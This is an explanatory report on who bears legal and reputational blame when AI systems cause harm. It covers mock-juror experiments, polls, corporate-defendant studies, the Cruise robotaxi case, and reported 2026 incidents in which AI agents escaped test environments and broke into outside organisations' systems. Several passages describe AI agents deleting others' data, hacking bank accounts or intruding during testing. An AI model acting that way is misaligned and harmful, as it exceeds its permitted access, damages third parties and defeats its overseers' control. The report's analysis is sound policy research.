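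## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

When the *Benavides* jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, it reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86m. How jurors divide the blame can therefore matter as much as whether they find the company liable. In polls, most people say the company behind an AI system should be responsible for the damage the system does. When they have to divide the fault for a particular accident, their answers vary much more. Some people blame the AI system itself, and because it cannot pay, someone else has to cover its share.

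### The mock juror experiment

The form that jurors fill in never lists an AI system, so real verdicts cannot show where that share goes. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 199 American adults online and asked each to judge two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. Neither defendant had intended harm.

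- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and a scammer used one of the recordings to extract a ransom from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI system's warning to see a doctor, and also followed a friend's advice to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which was trained on it and later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
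- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner told an AI agent to fix a slow website, and the agent made room on the server by deleting the records of a neighbour's shop.

Participants first learned a simplified version of the negligence test, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. In the second phase, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% among the other three. In the third phase, they saw how their percentages would turn into money and could change them again.

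Of the 190 participants whose answers the researchers analysed for this question, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one case. Participants did so most often where the system had contributed to the harm, in 40% of the responses about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data. The fault they assigned to the system was at most weakly related to how much capacity for planning or feeling they saw in the AI systems they used themselves.

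One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This reasoning is close to the autonomy defence, although nobody had argued it. Jurors can reach the same idea on their own even in California, which bars defendants from raising that defence.

### What the AI system's share costs the victim

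Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share of the blame ends up with the user or the victim instead of the company. They illustrate it with three participants who initially divided the blame in the manuscript case the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. The three then reallocated the AI system's 15% differently.

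The table applies their second answers to the $100,000 loss, assuming that the court deducts the author's own share and that each defendant pays only for its own fault, as in *Benavides*.

| Author / company / editor | Company owes | Editor owes | Author bears if both pay | Author bears if the editor cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35% | $55,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41% | $47,000 | $41,000 | $12,000 | $53,000 |
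| 25 / 30 / 45% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 | $70,000 |

The first participant gave the whole 15% to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion, which raised the company's from 40% to 47% (40 ÷ 85). The third added 15 points to the author's share and 10 to the editor's, and took 10 from the company's. Under the third allocation, the company owes $25,000 less than under the first, and the author bears $15,000 more, or $25,000 more if the editor has no money.

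A few American states, including Maryland, still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even partly at fault recovers nothing. In those states, the author would bear the full $100,000 under all three allocations.

### How much of the blame leaks?

The researchers report two figures because they measure leakage against two different starting points. If the company ought to take on the AI system's entire share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 responses that had faulted the AI, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. If scaling everybody up in proportion counts as neutral, blame leaked in 26 of 95 responses, or 27%. (The other two had put all the fault on the AI, which left no proportions to preserve.)

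Employment law supports the stricter standard. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. If an AI agent were in the employee's place and courts spread its 19% among all the parties instead, companies would have an incentive to replace employees with software, as Schneier warned. The proportional standard reflects how courts usually treat a defendant who cannot pay. In a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, one party was insolvent, so the court raised the other two parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

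The employment comparison is closer, because the company built the AI system and put it into service, whereas an insolvent defendant is a separate wrongdoer. But the 73% also includes every case in which a participant shifted fault to the user, and some users deserve it. For example, a user who gives an agent the password to a shared server without mentioning that another business is on it has arguably been careless. Neither figure measures how often jurors get the answer wrong.

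The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without being told that the AI system could not bear any. Some of the change may therefore have come from participants reconsidering their first answers.

The participants were also unrepresentative of American jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and a nearly perfect approval rating on the recruitment site, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses and lawyers dispute the facts, sometimes for weeks, and then have to persuade one another. The experiment is good evidence that some people shift blame from an AI system to its user or victim, but a trial could produce quite different percentages.

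### When jurors know what their percentages do

In the third phase, an on-screen calculator converted each participant's percentages into dollars. Two-thirds of the participants also learned a rule with a threshold at which a small change in fault greatly changes the amount paid. Contributory negligence is one such rule, and a milder version bars victims from recovering damages only if they bear at least half the fault. Another is joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. That defendant can then try to recover the other defendants' shares. The researchers also tested a version in which the victim can collect the whole award only from a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

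Few jurors adjusted their findings out of sympathy to get the victim paid. After participants learned about a threshold, 10 of 258 responses (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had learned only rules without one. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of responses on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points.

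The participants who did cross the threshold tended to give either a new reason based on the facts or none for the change. One raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led users to believe their data was safe, though the case description mentioned no such assurance. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the same explanation.

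An earlier study of real verdicts points to a larger effect. Eli Best and John Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to find a victim more than 50% at fault in states where the victim would then get nothing. The states may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that jurors were manipulating the result. The experiment gave participants little reason to manipulate it, because the researchers did not tell them how much money any party had. Under joint and several liability, jurors may be tempted to find a rich company 1% at fault so that somebody can pay the victim, and jurors in a case against Google would already know that it is rich.

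### Joint and several liability for AI

Most American states have restricted joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI when the deployer and the user were both careless and together caused a harm that cannot be divided between them. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for certain kinds of pollution. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also imposes joint and several liability, but only among businesses liable for a defective product, so it is a weaker precedent for making a company cover its user's share.

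In the manuscript example, the proposal would help the author most under the third allocation. If the editor could not pay, the author could collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000, and the company would be left with a claim against the editor. The author would still lose $25,000 for the author's own share. The proposal corrects leakage to the user but not leakage to the victim, which was the only kind in 23 of the 97 responses.

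The usual objection is that a defendant may have to pay for someone else's carelessness. If a jury put 1% of the fault on the company, 80% on the user and 19% on the victim, the company could owe $81,000 of $100,000 in damages. The researchers accept that this might slow down smaller AI businesses, but they think the stronger incentives to prevent harm outweigh this drawback. Their results give some evidence that jurors would not often invent fault to make a company pay, but this evidence covers only companies whose wealth the jurors do not know.

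The exception would not affect a claim by Hugging Face. OpenAI both developed the agents and ran the test, so no outside user could share the blame.

### Drivers, judges and hiring software

Earlier experiments found that a careless human can reduce the blame people place on a machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described crashes in which a car with two drivers, one who drove and one who could intervene, killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a machine or a human. If both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. On a 100-point scale, a fully autonomous car and its maker together scored 76 for blame and causal responsibility. When a human backup driver also failed to act, the score fell to 60, although the software had made the same mistake.

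The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and colleagues still warned that juries might be too lenient towards the makers of partly automated cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better. The split in *Benavides* fits their finding, but McGee was also pressing the accelerator, so the verdict supports it only weakly.

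Machines receive more blame when there is no human to share it. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported that the 967 trial judges they studied assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an identical accident. The judges also treated the same injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports the opposite result for discrimination. Most of its eight studies were about a technology company whose screening process gave women low ratings. In the last study, 225 men in the United States and Canada rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination. The average was 67 out of 100 when a human specialist had rated the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had.

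Participants had read that the claim required intentional prejudice, and they saw less of it in an algorithm, so the lower score does not necessarily mean they were too lenient with the company. A claim that did not depend on intent might have produced a smaller difference, or none.

In another of the studies, when participants learned that the algorithm came from a software company known for treating women badly, their outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as for a human who discriminated (5.85). It averaged 4.96 when the software company treated women and men equally. Evidence about the people behind a system can thus restore much of the anger that is lost when an algorithm, rather than a person, discriminates. This may be one reason for LASST to focus on the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

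*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, proposes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which would explain both patterns. After an accident, people give a human driver some credit for having meant no harm, but they don't give a car the same credit. When the wrong consists largely of a bad motive, as in discrimination, people judge a machine less harshly than a human because they doubt that it has such a motive.

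### An AI agent that hacks bank accounts

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the 2026 intrusions. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. In a second study, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking, and they blamed the user far more, by 87 to 47. It made little difference whether the AI had chosen only its method or had also set the goal of getting money.

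People still blamed the AI less than a human who made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack. Blame for the human averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI.

Another version added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants then rated the user as less responsible, but their view of the AI hardly changed. They thought the developer and the AI had contributed about equally to the losses, even though the AI had done the hacking. Telling people that an agent acted by itself may therefore reduce blame for its user more than for its developer.

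The two experiments used different response formats, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame both the AI and the developer heavily. Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to assign shares that added up to 100%, as jurors often do, so giving the AI more meant giving someone else less. They had also learned a legal test of fault first, which may be why most of them gave the AI nothing.

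People can also blame users when the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in a follow-up published in 2026, 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had looked only once at a brain scan that the AI had flagged, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked twice. However, Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that in the team's earlier work, jurors perceived less liability when they knew how often the system made mistakes.

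### Blame, punishment and payment

Someone can, without contradiction, blame an AI system, think punishing it is pointless and want its developer to pay, because these are three separate judgments. Blame is a view about who behaved badly. Punishment makes the wrongdoer suffer in order to exact retribution, deter others or bring about reform. Payment settles who bears the loss and need not involve blame, just as an insurer pays for a fire without having done anything wrong.

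*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) surveyed 3,315 US residents. They wanted to punish automated agents for harm, even though they saw little awareness in them and doubted that punishment would deter the agents or satisfy the need for retribution. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed designers and users more when an AI system's decision seemed harmful or unfair, but blamed the system itself about as much either way.

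In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in legal damages in 37 scenarios. The participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors similarly wrote that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

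When courts divide damages by fault, the amount each party pays depends on its share of the blame. A juror who thinks that the AI system was mostly to blame but that the developer should pay cannot say this directly on the verdict form. The juror can make the developer pay more by raising its percentage of fault, but that may mean declaring the developer more careless than the juror believes it was. Strict liability weakens this link between payment and blame.

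### What people tell pollsters

After the intrusions of 2026, YouGov asked the British public who should be held most accountable when AI systems get into other organisations' computers during internal testing. A majority (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had breached. On preventing such incidents, 64% thought companies should be legally liable for damage their AI causes, while 24% favoured industry self-regulation. YouGov's summary does not give the sample size or survey dates.

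*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, found similar support for liability. In the poll, 59% agreed that people harmed by misleading, illegal or faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable for damages. Only 20% wanted Congress to protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, and 21% were unsure. But the option to protect companies was hard to choose because its example of unintended harm was "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". More people would probably have chosen it if the example had been milder, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong train time.

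People who want an AI company held responsible for harm do not necessarily want the same for every technology company involved. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,000 US adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content first.

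None of these questions described a victim who had made a mistake. In Nguyen and colleagues' data-loss case, participants read that the shop owner had ignored two emails recommending backups. With the AI system excluded, they gave the owner an average of 41% of the fault. Only 7% of YouGov's respondents put the main responsibility on the breached company, but they had not heard the evidence about its security record that a defence lawyer could present in court.

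## Does public anger change verdicts, enforcement or company conduct?

Most people tell pollsters that AI companies should be held responsible for what their systems do, but that opinion affects a company only when jurors, customers, investors or officials act on it. Jurors treat corporations more harshly than individuals, though apparently not because corporations are rich. Investors punish companies heavily for cheating customers but hardly at all for harming third parties. Officials can act on public anger within weeks, but mainly where they already have strong powers, such as the ability to suspend a permit.

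### Do juries punish deep pockets?

Defence lawyers often complain that jurors take money from whichever defendant is richest, and real verdicts seem to support them. Audrey Chin and Mark Peterson examined more than 9,000 civil cases decided in Cook County, Illinois, between 1959 and 1979. After adjusting for the type of case, they found that corporations paid more than individuals, and governments paid more still, according to a review by Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026). But the cases against corporations may have been stronger in ways the records did not show.

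To get around that problem, Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, gave 201 students a story that varied only in the name of the defendant. Five workers clearing a building lot inhaled something toxic and suffered lung damage. Half the students read that "Mr. Jones" had hired the workers, and half that the "Jones Corporation" had. Students who read about the corporation awarded more than twice as much for pain and suffering. They also rated the corporation as more reckless and more likely to be guilty of criminal negligence (3.51 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 for Mr. Jones).

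The students also assumed that the corporation was better insured and less likely to go bankrupt, so wealth could still have explained the result. In *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1996), the psychologist Robert MacCoun separated the effect of wealth from that of being a corporation by adding a rich individual. In the first of two experiments, 256 people from a Californian jury pool judged six injury cases. In one, a customer slipped on spilled yogurt in a snack shop. The defendant was a man who ran the shop alone, a man who owned a profitable chain of five shops, or a corporation that owned the same chain. Liability ratings on a 14-point scale averaged 8.90 for the poor man, 8.99 for the rich man and 9.59 for the corporation.

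The second experiment gave the same toxic lot scenario to 209 potential jurors and varied whether the defendant wanted the land for private use or for business. The table shows the average award, counting a finding of no liability as zero.

| Purpose of clearing the land | Poor individual | Rich individual | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | $80,353 | $85,000 | $142,052 |
| Business | $98,188 | $124,306 | $114,433 |

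Wealth by itself made no statistically significant difference to the awards in either experiment. Jurors awarded about as much against a rich man improving his own property as against a poor one, but when the rich man was developing the property for business, they treated him much like a corporation.

MacCoun considered several reasons jurors might be harder on corporations. They may distrust anyone who acts for profit, or find it easier to take money from an organisation than from a person they can see. They may also expect a corporation to be more careful, the explanation Hans prefers. Hans and Ermann pointed out that a company has specialists and an organised way of making decisions, so people assume it can foresee more than an individual could.

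That higher standard is not obviously a bias. Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position, and MacCoun suggested that jurors could properly consider what a reasonable *corporation* would have done. A developer that employs security experts to test hacking agents would then have more trouble than a hobbyist persuading jurors that it had not foreseen a break-in. The jury consultant Monroy also warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

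The experiments have limits. The effects were small, and in the second experiment the corporation was not significantly more likely to be found liable. Participants did not deliberate. They also thought the corporation was somewhat richer than the rich man, although both were described as having the same assets. Adjusting for this removed the corporate effect in the first experiment but not in the second. Most importantly, MacCoun's richest defendants were modest businesses, so jurors might react differently to a company worth a trillion dollars.

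*Twelve Merry Men?* (Lee and Waters, 2009) reports that experiments tend to suggest the "Robin Hood" jury is a myth, while studies of real verdicts tend to find that the defendant's identity affects the outcome. MacCoun's result is consistent with both findings, because a corporation can fare worse than a person for reasons other than its wealth.

Jurors' hostility to companies is also weaker than defendants fear. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hans's later research found jurors were suspicious of the injured people who sued. In MacCoun's second experiment, only 11 awards exceeded the $193,000 the plaintiff asked for. He thought jurors were probably going easy on individual defendants more than they were inflating awards against corporations.

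General attitudes to big business poorly predict what a particular juror will do. Haselow and colleagues surveyed 500 people eligible for jury service in five federal court districts, including the one that covers San Francisco. Older people were more sympathetic to large companies facing lawsuits financed by outside investors, but the best statistical model, which combined age with several beliefs about companies, explained only 17% of the variation in attitudes. Several of the researchers work or have worked in trial consulting, which sells this kind of research, but they too warn lawyers against assuming that jurors are harder on wealthy defendants.

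### What jurors learn about a company's money

American judges usually keep a defendant's finances from jurors while they decide fault and compensation. Under the federal rules of evidence, evidence is relevant only if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A company's bank balance does not show whether it sealed off a test properly or what a victim lost. A judge can exclude even slightly relevant evidence if it risks prejudicing the jury.

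Punitive damages are the main exception. Courts have traditionally let jurors consider a defendant's wealth in deciding how large a punishment needs to be, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained in one opinion. Abraham and Jeffries, who want to end the exception, write in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* that evidence of wealth encourages jurors to speculate about misconduct that nobody has proved. If a company does the same kind of business every day, jurors may assume it has wronged many other people too.

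Some states divide the trial in two. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Bifurcated trial* (1995), a defendant can ask that the jury decide liability and compensation before it hears evidence that relates solely to punitive damages. California has a similar rule for evidence of a defendant's finances. These rules protect a rich but obscure defendant well, but they do less for OpenAI or Google because jurors have read about their wealth for years.

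Anger can have its greatest effect on punitive damages. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked people eligible for jury service in Texas to judge companies that had injured someone. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely the company deserved punishment, but their dollar awards varied widely. They also set higher sums for larger firms. A company's wealth may therefore have little effect on whether jurors blame it but a substantial effect on how they punish it. The main restraints on an angry jury are the judge, who can reduce the award, and the constitutional limit on punitive damages.

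### How investors price a scandal

Far more scandals affect a company's share price than reach a jury. The share price reflects the profits investors expect, so if customers are likely to leave, it should fall before any of them do. Economists subtract what the company will have to pay in fines and damages from the resulting loss, and call the remainder a reputational penalty.

To measure it they use an event study, which compares the actual return on a share with the return it would normally have earned on the same day:

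abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. The researcher uses earlier trading to estimate *α* and *β*, which describe how the share usually moves with the market.

Suppose a company is worth £10bn, its shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, and *α* is zero. The market rises 1% on the day a scandal breaks, but the company's shares fall 0.8%. The abnormal return is −0.8% − 1.2%, or −2%, a loss of £200m. If the company must pay £30m in fines and compensation, the other £170m is the estimated reputational penalty.

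That subtraction is difficult in the United States, because news of a case often comes out over years. At each stage, investors have to guess how large the fines and settlements will be, and a wrong guess can look like a loss of reputation.

Even so, American studies of corporate fraud have found that companies lose much more from damaged reputations than from legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, attributed most of the fall in share prices to lost reputation and only a small part to fines and other legal costs. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined companies that had published false accounts. After excluding the losses that occurred because those accounts had inflated the share price, it found that the loss from damaged reputation was still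 more than 7.5 times as large as the legal penalties.

British cases allow a cleaner test because, for about a decade, the Financial Services Authority announced a case against a company only after it had finished investigating and set the penalty, and shareholders rarely sued afterwards. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 announcements by the authority and the London Stock Exchange and kept the 40 with the cleanest data.

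In the three days around the announcement, the companies lost an average of 1.68% of their market value, after adjusting for normal market movements. Fines averaged 0.15% of company value and compensation 0.12%. Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines, although it was about five times the fines and compensation combined. *The Times* had written in 2009 that companies saw these fines as "no different from paying the quarterly phone bill", but that comparison leaves out the reputational loss.

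### Customers matter more than bystanders

Almost all of that loss came from the 26 of the 40 cases in which the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, the company had wronged third parties, for instance through weak checks against money laundering.

| Average share of company value | Customers or investors wronged | Third parties wronged |
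|---|---|---|
| Abnormal share price movement | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Estimated reputational effect | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small gains in the last column were not statistically significant, so the best estimate is that harming third parties had no effect on reputation. Fines were higher when third parties were harmed, so lenient regulators cannot explain the difference.

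The likely reason is self-interest. Customers who learn that a bank has cheated other customers have grounds to leave or demand better terms. If the bank instead failed to check someone else's money, they still get the same service at the same price, and may disapprove without moving their accounts.

Pollution shows the same pattern on a larger scale, since its victims are often neighbours who buy nothing from the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss roughly equalled their legal penalties, leaving no substantial part to attribute to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this with the original data and also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases.

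*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution research, found no significant relationship between a company's size and its legal penalties. Lott and his colleagues took this as evidence against the view that large companies receive unusually light penalties. But a penalty that does not grow with the company is a smaller share of a larger company's value. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies also lost a smaller percentage of their value to reputational damage, though this result was only marginally significant. They suggest that investors already know more about large companies, so they learn less from each new scandal.

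If AI agents follow this pattern, the market will probably impose little penalty on developers whose agents break into outsiders' computers. A customer who is happy with a developer's model has no direct reason to stop paying for it because it damaged a stranger's server. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties because the market penalizes those wrongs so little.

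The pattern may not hold. Half of the 14 third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would find shocking. A spectacular break-in might provoke a stronger reaction. Customers can also learn something about the product they are using from an agent's behaviour, whereas drivers learn nothing about an oil company's petrol from a spill. A business that has given an agent its passwords may well worry when the same developer's agents steal someone else's. But some customers may take the news as proof that the model is very capable.

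The public mood may also affect reputational losses. Other things being equal, these losses were about two percentage points larger after the financial crisis began in 2007. Armour and colleagues had expected smaller losses, because regulators became more active and each case should have been less of a surprise. The public was furious with banks at the time, but customers also had new reasons to fear for their money, and share prices don't show how much each contributed.

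### How Cruise lost its robotaxi business

The best-documented case of an AI company losing its business after harming a bystander is that of Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

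The first public accounts focused on the fleeing driver, and Cruise encouraged this by showing journalists video of the first impact but not of the dragging. It met officials the next day, including staff from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its cars. The DMV later said it had seen only the video up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

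The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

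The official penalties came much later.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash | About 8 months |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5m | Incomplete crash reports | About 12 months |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | False report to a federal investigation | About 13 months |

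The last of these was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which Cruise admitted submitting the false report. All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials, not for dragging a pedestrian. They totalled about $2.1m. GM lost about $8m a day on Cruise in the three months before the crash, so the penalties equalled roughly six hours of losses. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8m and $12m to settle her claim.

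In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10bn since 2016. GM had spent most of that money before the crash, so the whole sum should not be counted as a penalty for it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had made both problems worse, because Cruise earned nothing from driverless rides while Waymo kept growing.

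Public anger alone does not explain why the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, because Waymo faced the same anger in San Francisco and kept its permits. A crowd burned one of Waymo's cars in February 2024. Firefighters had complained for months about robotaxis blocking their way, and protesters had disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, but the Public Utilities Commission still voted 3–1 in August 2023 to let both companies charge for rides at all hours. The decisive factors were Cruise's crash, what it told the DMV, and the DMV's power to suspend a permit without waiting for a trial.

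Reputation probably explains the nationwide halt better. Officials in Texas and Arizona had not ordered Cruise to stop, but the company parked its driverless cars there too, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. It may also have feared that those states would follow California.

Officials who are just as angry with an AI developer usually have no permit to suspend, so they must start with a letter, a subpoena or a lawsuit.

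### What the 2026 intrusions cost the developers

OpenAI changed its conduct quickly after the Hugging Face intrusion. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late July 2026 that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. Pausing training can cost a company more than a fine when it is racing competitors, although nobody has published an estimate of what this pause cost.

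It is hard to tell whether public anger caused the pause. OpenAI had its own reasons to find out how its agents had escaped before training more of them. It was also seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, and Altman was in Washington that week to meet officials. A pause would have looked responsible to them and to the public.

The same day, in a public letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They were using the moment to ask for rules that would also bind their competitors. An employee who signs a letter does the company much less harm than one who resigns, and there is no public evidence that the intrusions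 led many employees to leave.

There is also no public evidence that either company lost a significant number of customers because of the intrusions. A change in sales would be hard to interpret, since every few months new models and price cuts lead some customers to switch developers.

An event study cannot settle the question for OpenAI, because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Microsoft is listed, and it held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth about $135bn. If the intrusion had cut OpenAI's value by 5%, Microsoft would have lost less than $7bn, well within an ordinary day's movement in Microsoft's market value.

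Anthropic went public in November, months after disclosing that its own agents had intruded into three organisations. Investors still valued it at well over a trillion dollars. They might have paid more if the intrusions had never happened, but the disclosure clearly did not deter them, as the British research would lead us to expect, since the known victims were outsiders.

Hugging Face tried to use the publicity to get compensation without going to court. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for the agents' complete activity records, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also demanded $100m of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

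The sum was probably far more than a court would have awarded for the cleanup, so asking for it in public was a reasonable gamble. Delangue could not force OpenAI to answer, though. A lawsuit might have won less money, but a judge could have ordered OpenAI to hand over the records.

### Elected enforcers

Voters choose the attorney general in 43 American states, so these officials have a more direct reason to respond to public anger than federal prosecutors do. Hans and Ermann noted that prosecutors consider public attitudes when deciding whether to charge someone. They cited David Pritchard, who found in 1986 that Milwaukee prosecutors were less likely to plea bargain in homicide cases that newspapers had covered at length. The amount of coverage may partly reflect how serious a killing was, so this does not prove that the coverage influenced the prosecutors' decisions.

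The actions against OpenAI fit this account only loosely. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order over the intrusions five weeks before the state elected its next attorney general. But Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, which gave the state new evidence and a reason to ask for more.

Elected officials can also choose which public anger to act on. The same Florida attorney general asked a court to overturn the Autopilot verdict against Tesla, even though a Florida jury had reached it. Rich companies can also push back. In 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started with more than $100m to support candidates who favoured light regulation. The fund can concentrate on AI regulation, while a voter angry about an intrusion has other issues to weigh.

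Public pressure is most useful at the start of a case, when it can lead an attorney general to assign lawyers to a complicated investigation that would otherwise lose out to easier ones. After that, a judge has to decide whether the law was broken.

### When the facts arrive late

People usually become angry about an incident before anyone has investigated it. The disputed facts about the Medicare portal show that early outrage can overstate what an AI agent did. In the Hugging Face case, early accounts understated what OpenAI knew. On 26 August, more than a month after the first outcry, OpenAI published a report acknowledging that it had seen its models escape from their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). For a negligence claim, this admission is far more damaging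 than the break-in itself, because it concerns what people at the company knew and did beforehand.

The Cruise case was similar. The crash looked at first like an accident caused by somebody else, and the worst information came out three weeks later. If people had lost interest by then, fewer would have asked what the video left out.

The opposite danger is that officials commit to an explanation that turns out to be wrong. In 2009 and 2010, many Americans believed that faulty electronics were making Toyota cars accelerate on their own. The government asked NASA engineers to investigate, and in 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could have caused the dangerous incidents. But in 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed Toyota's software for a fatal crash.

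However, Toyota had misled the public about two mechanical problems: floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. In March 2014, four years after public anger peaked, it agreed to pay $1.2bn under a deferred prosecution agreement over its misleading statements. Prosecutors did not need the anger to last, because they had an investigation under way and documents showing what the company had known.

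## What would make liability work against a rich company?

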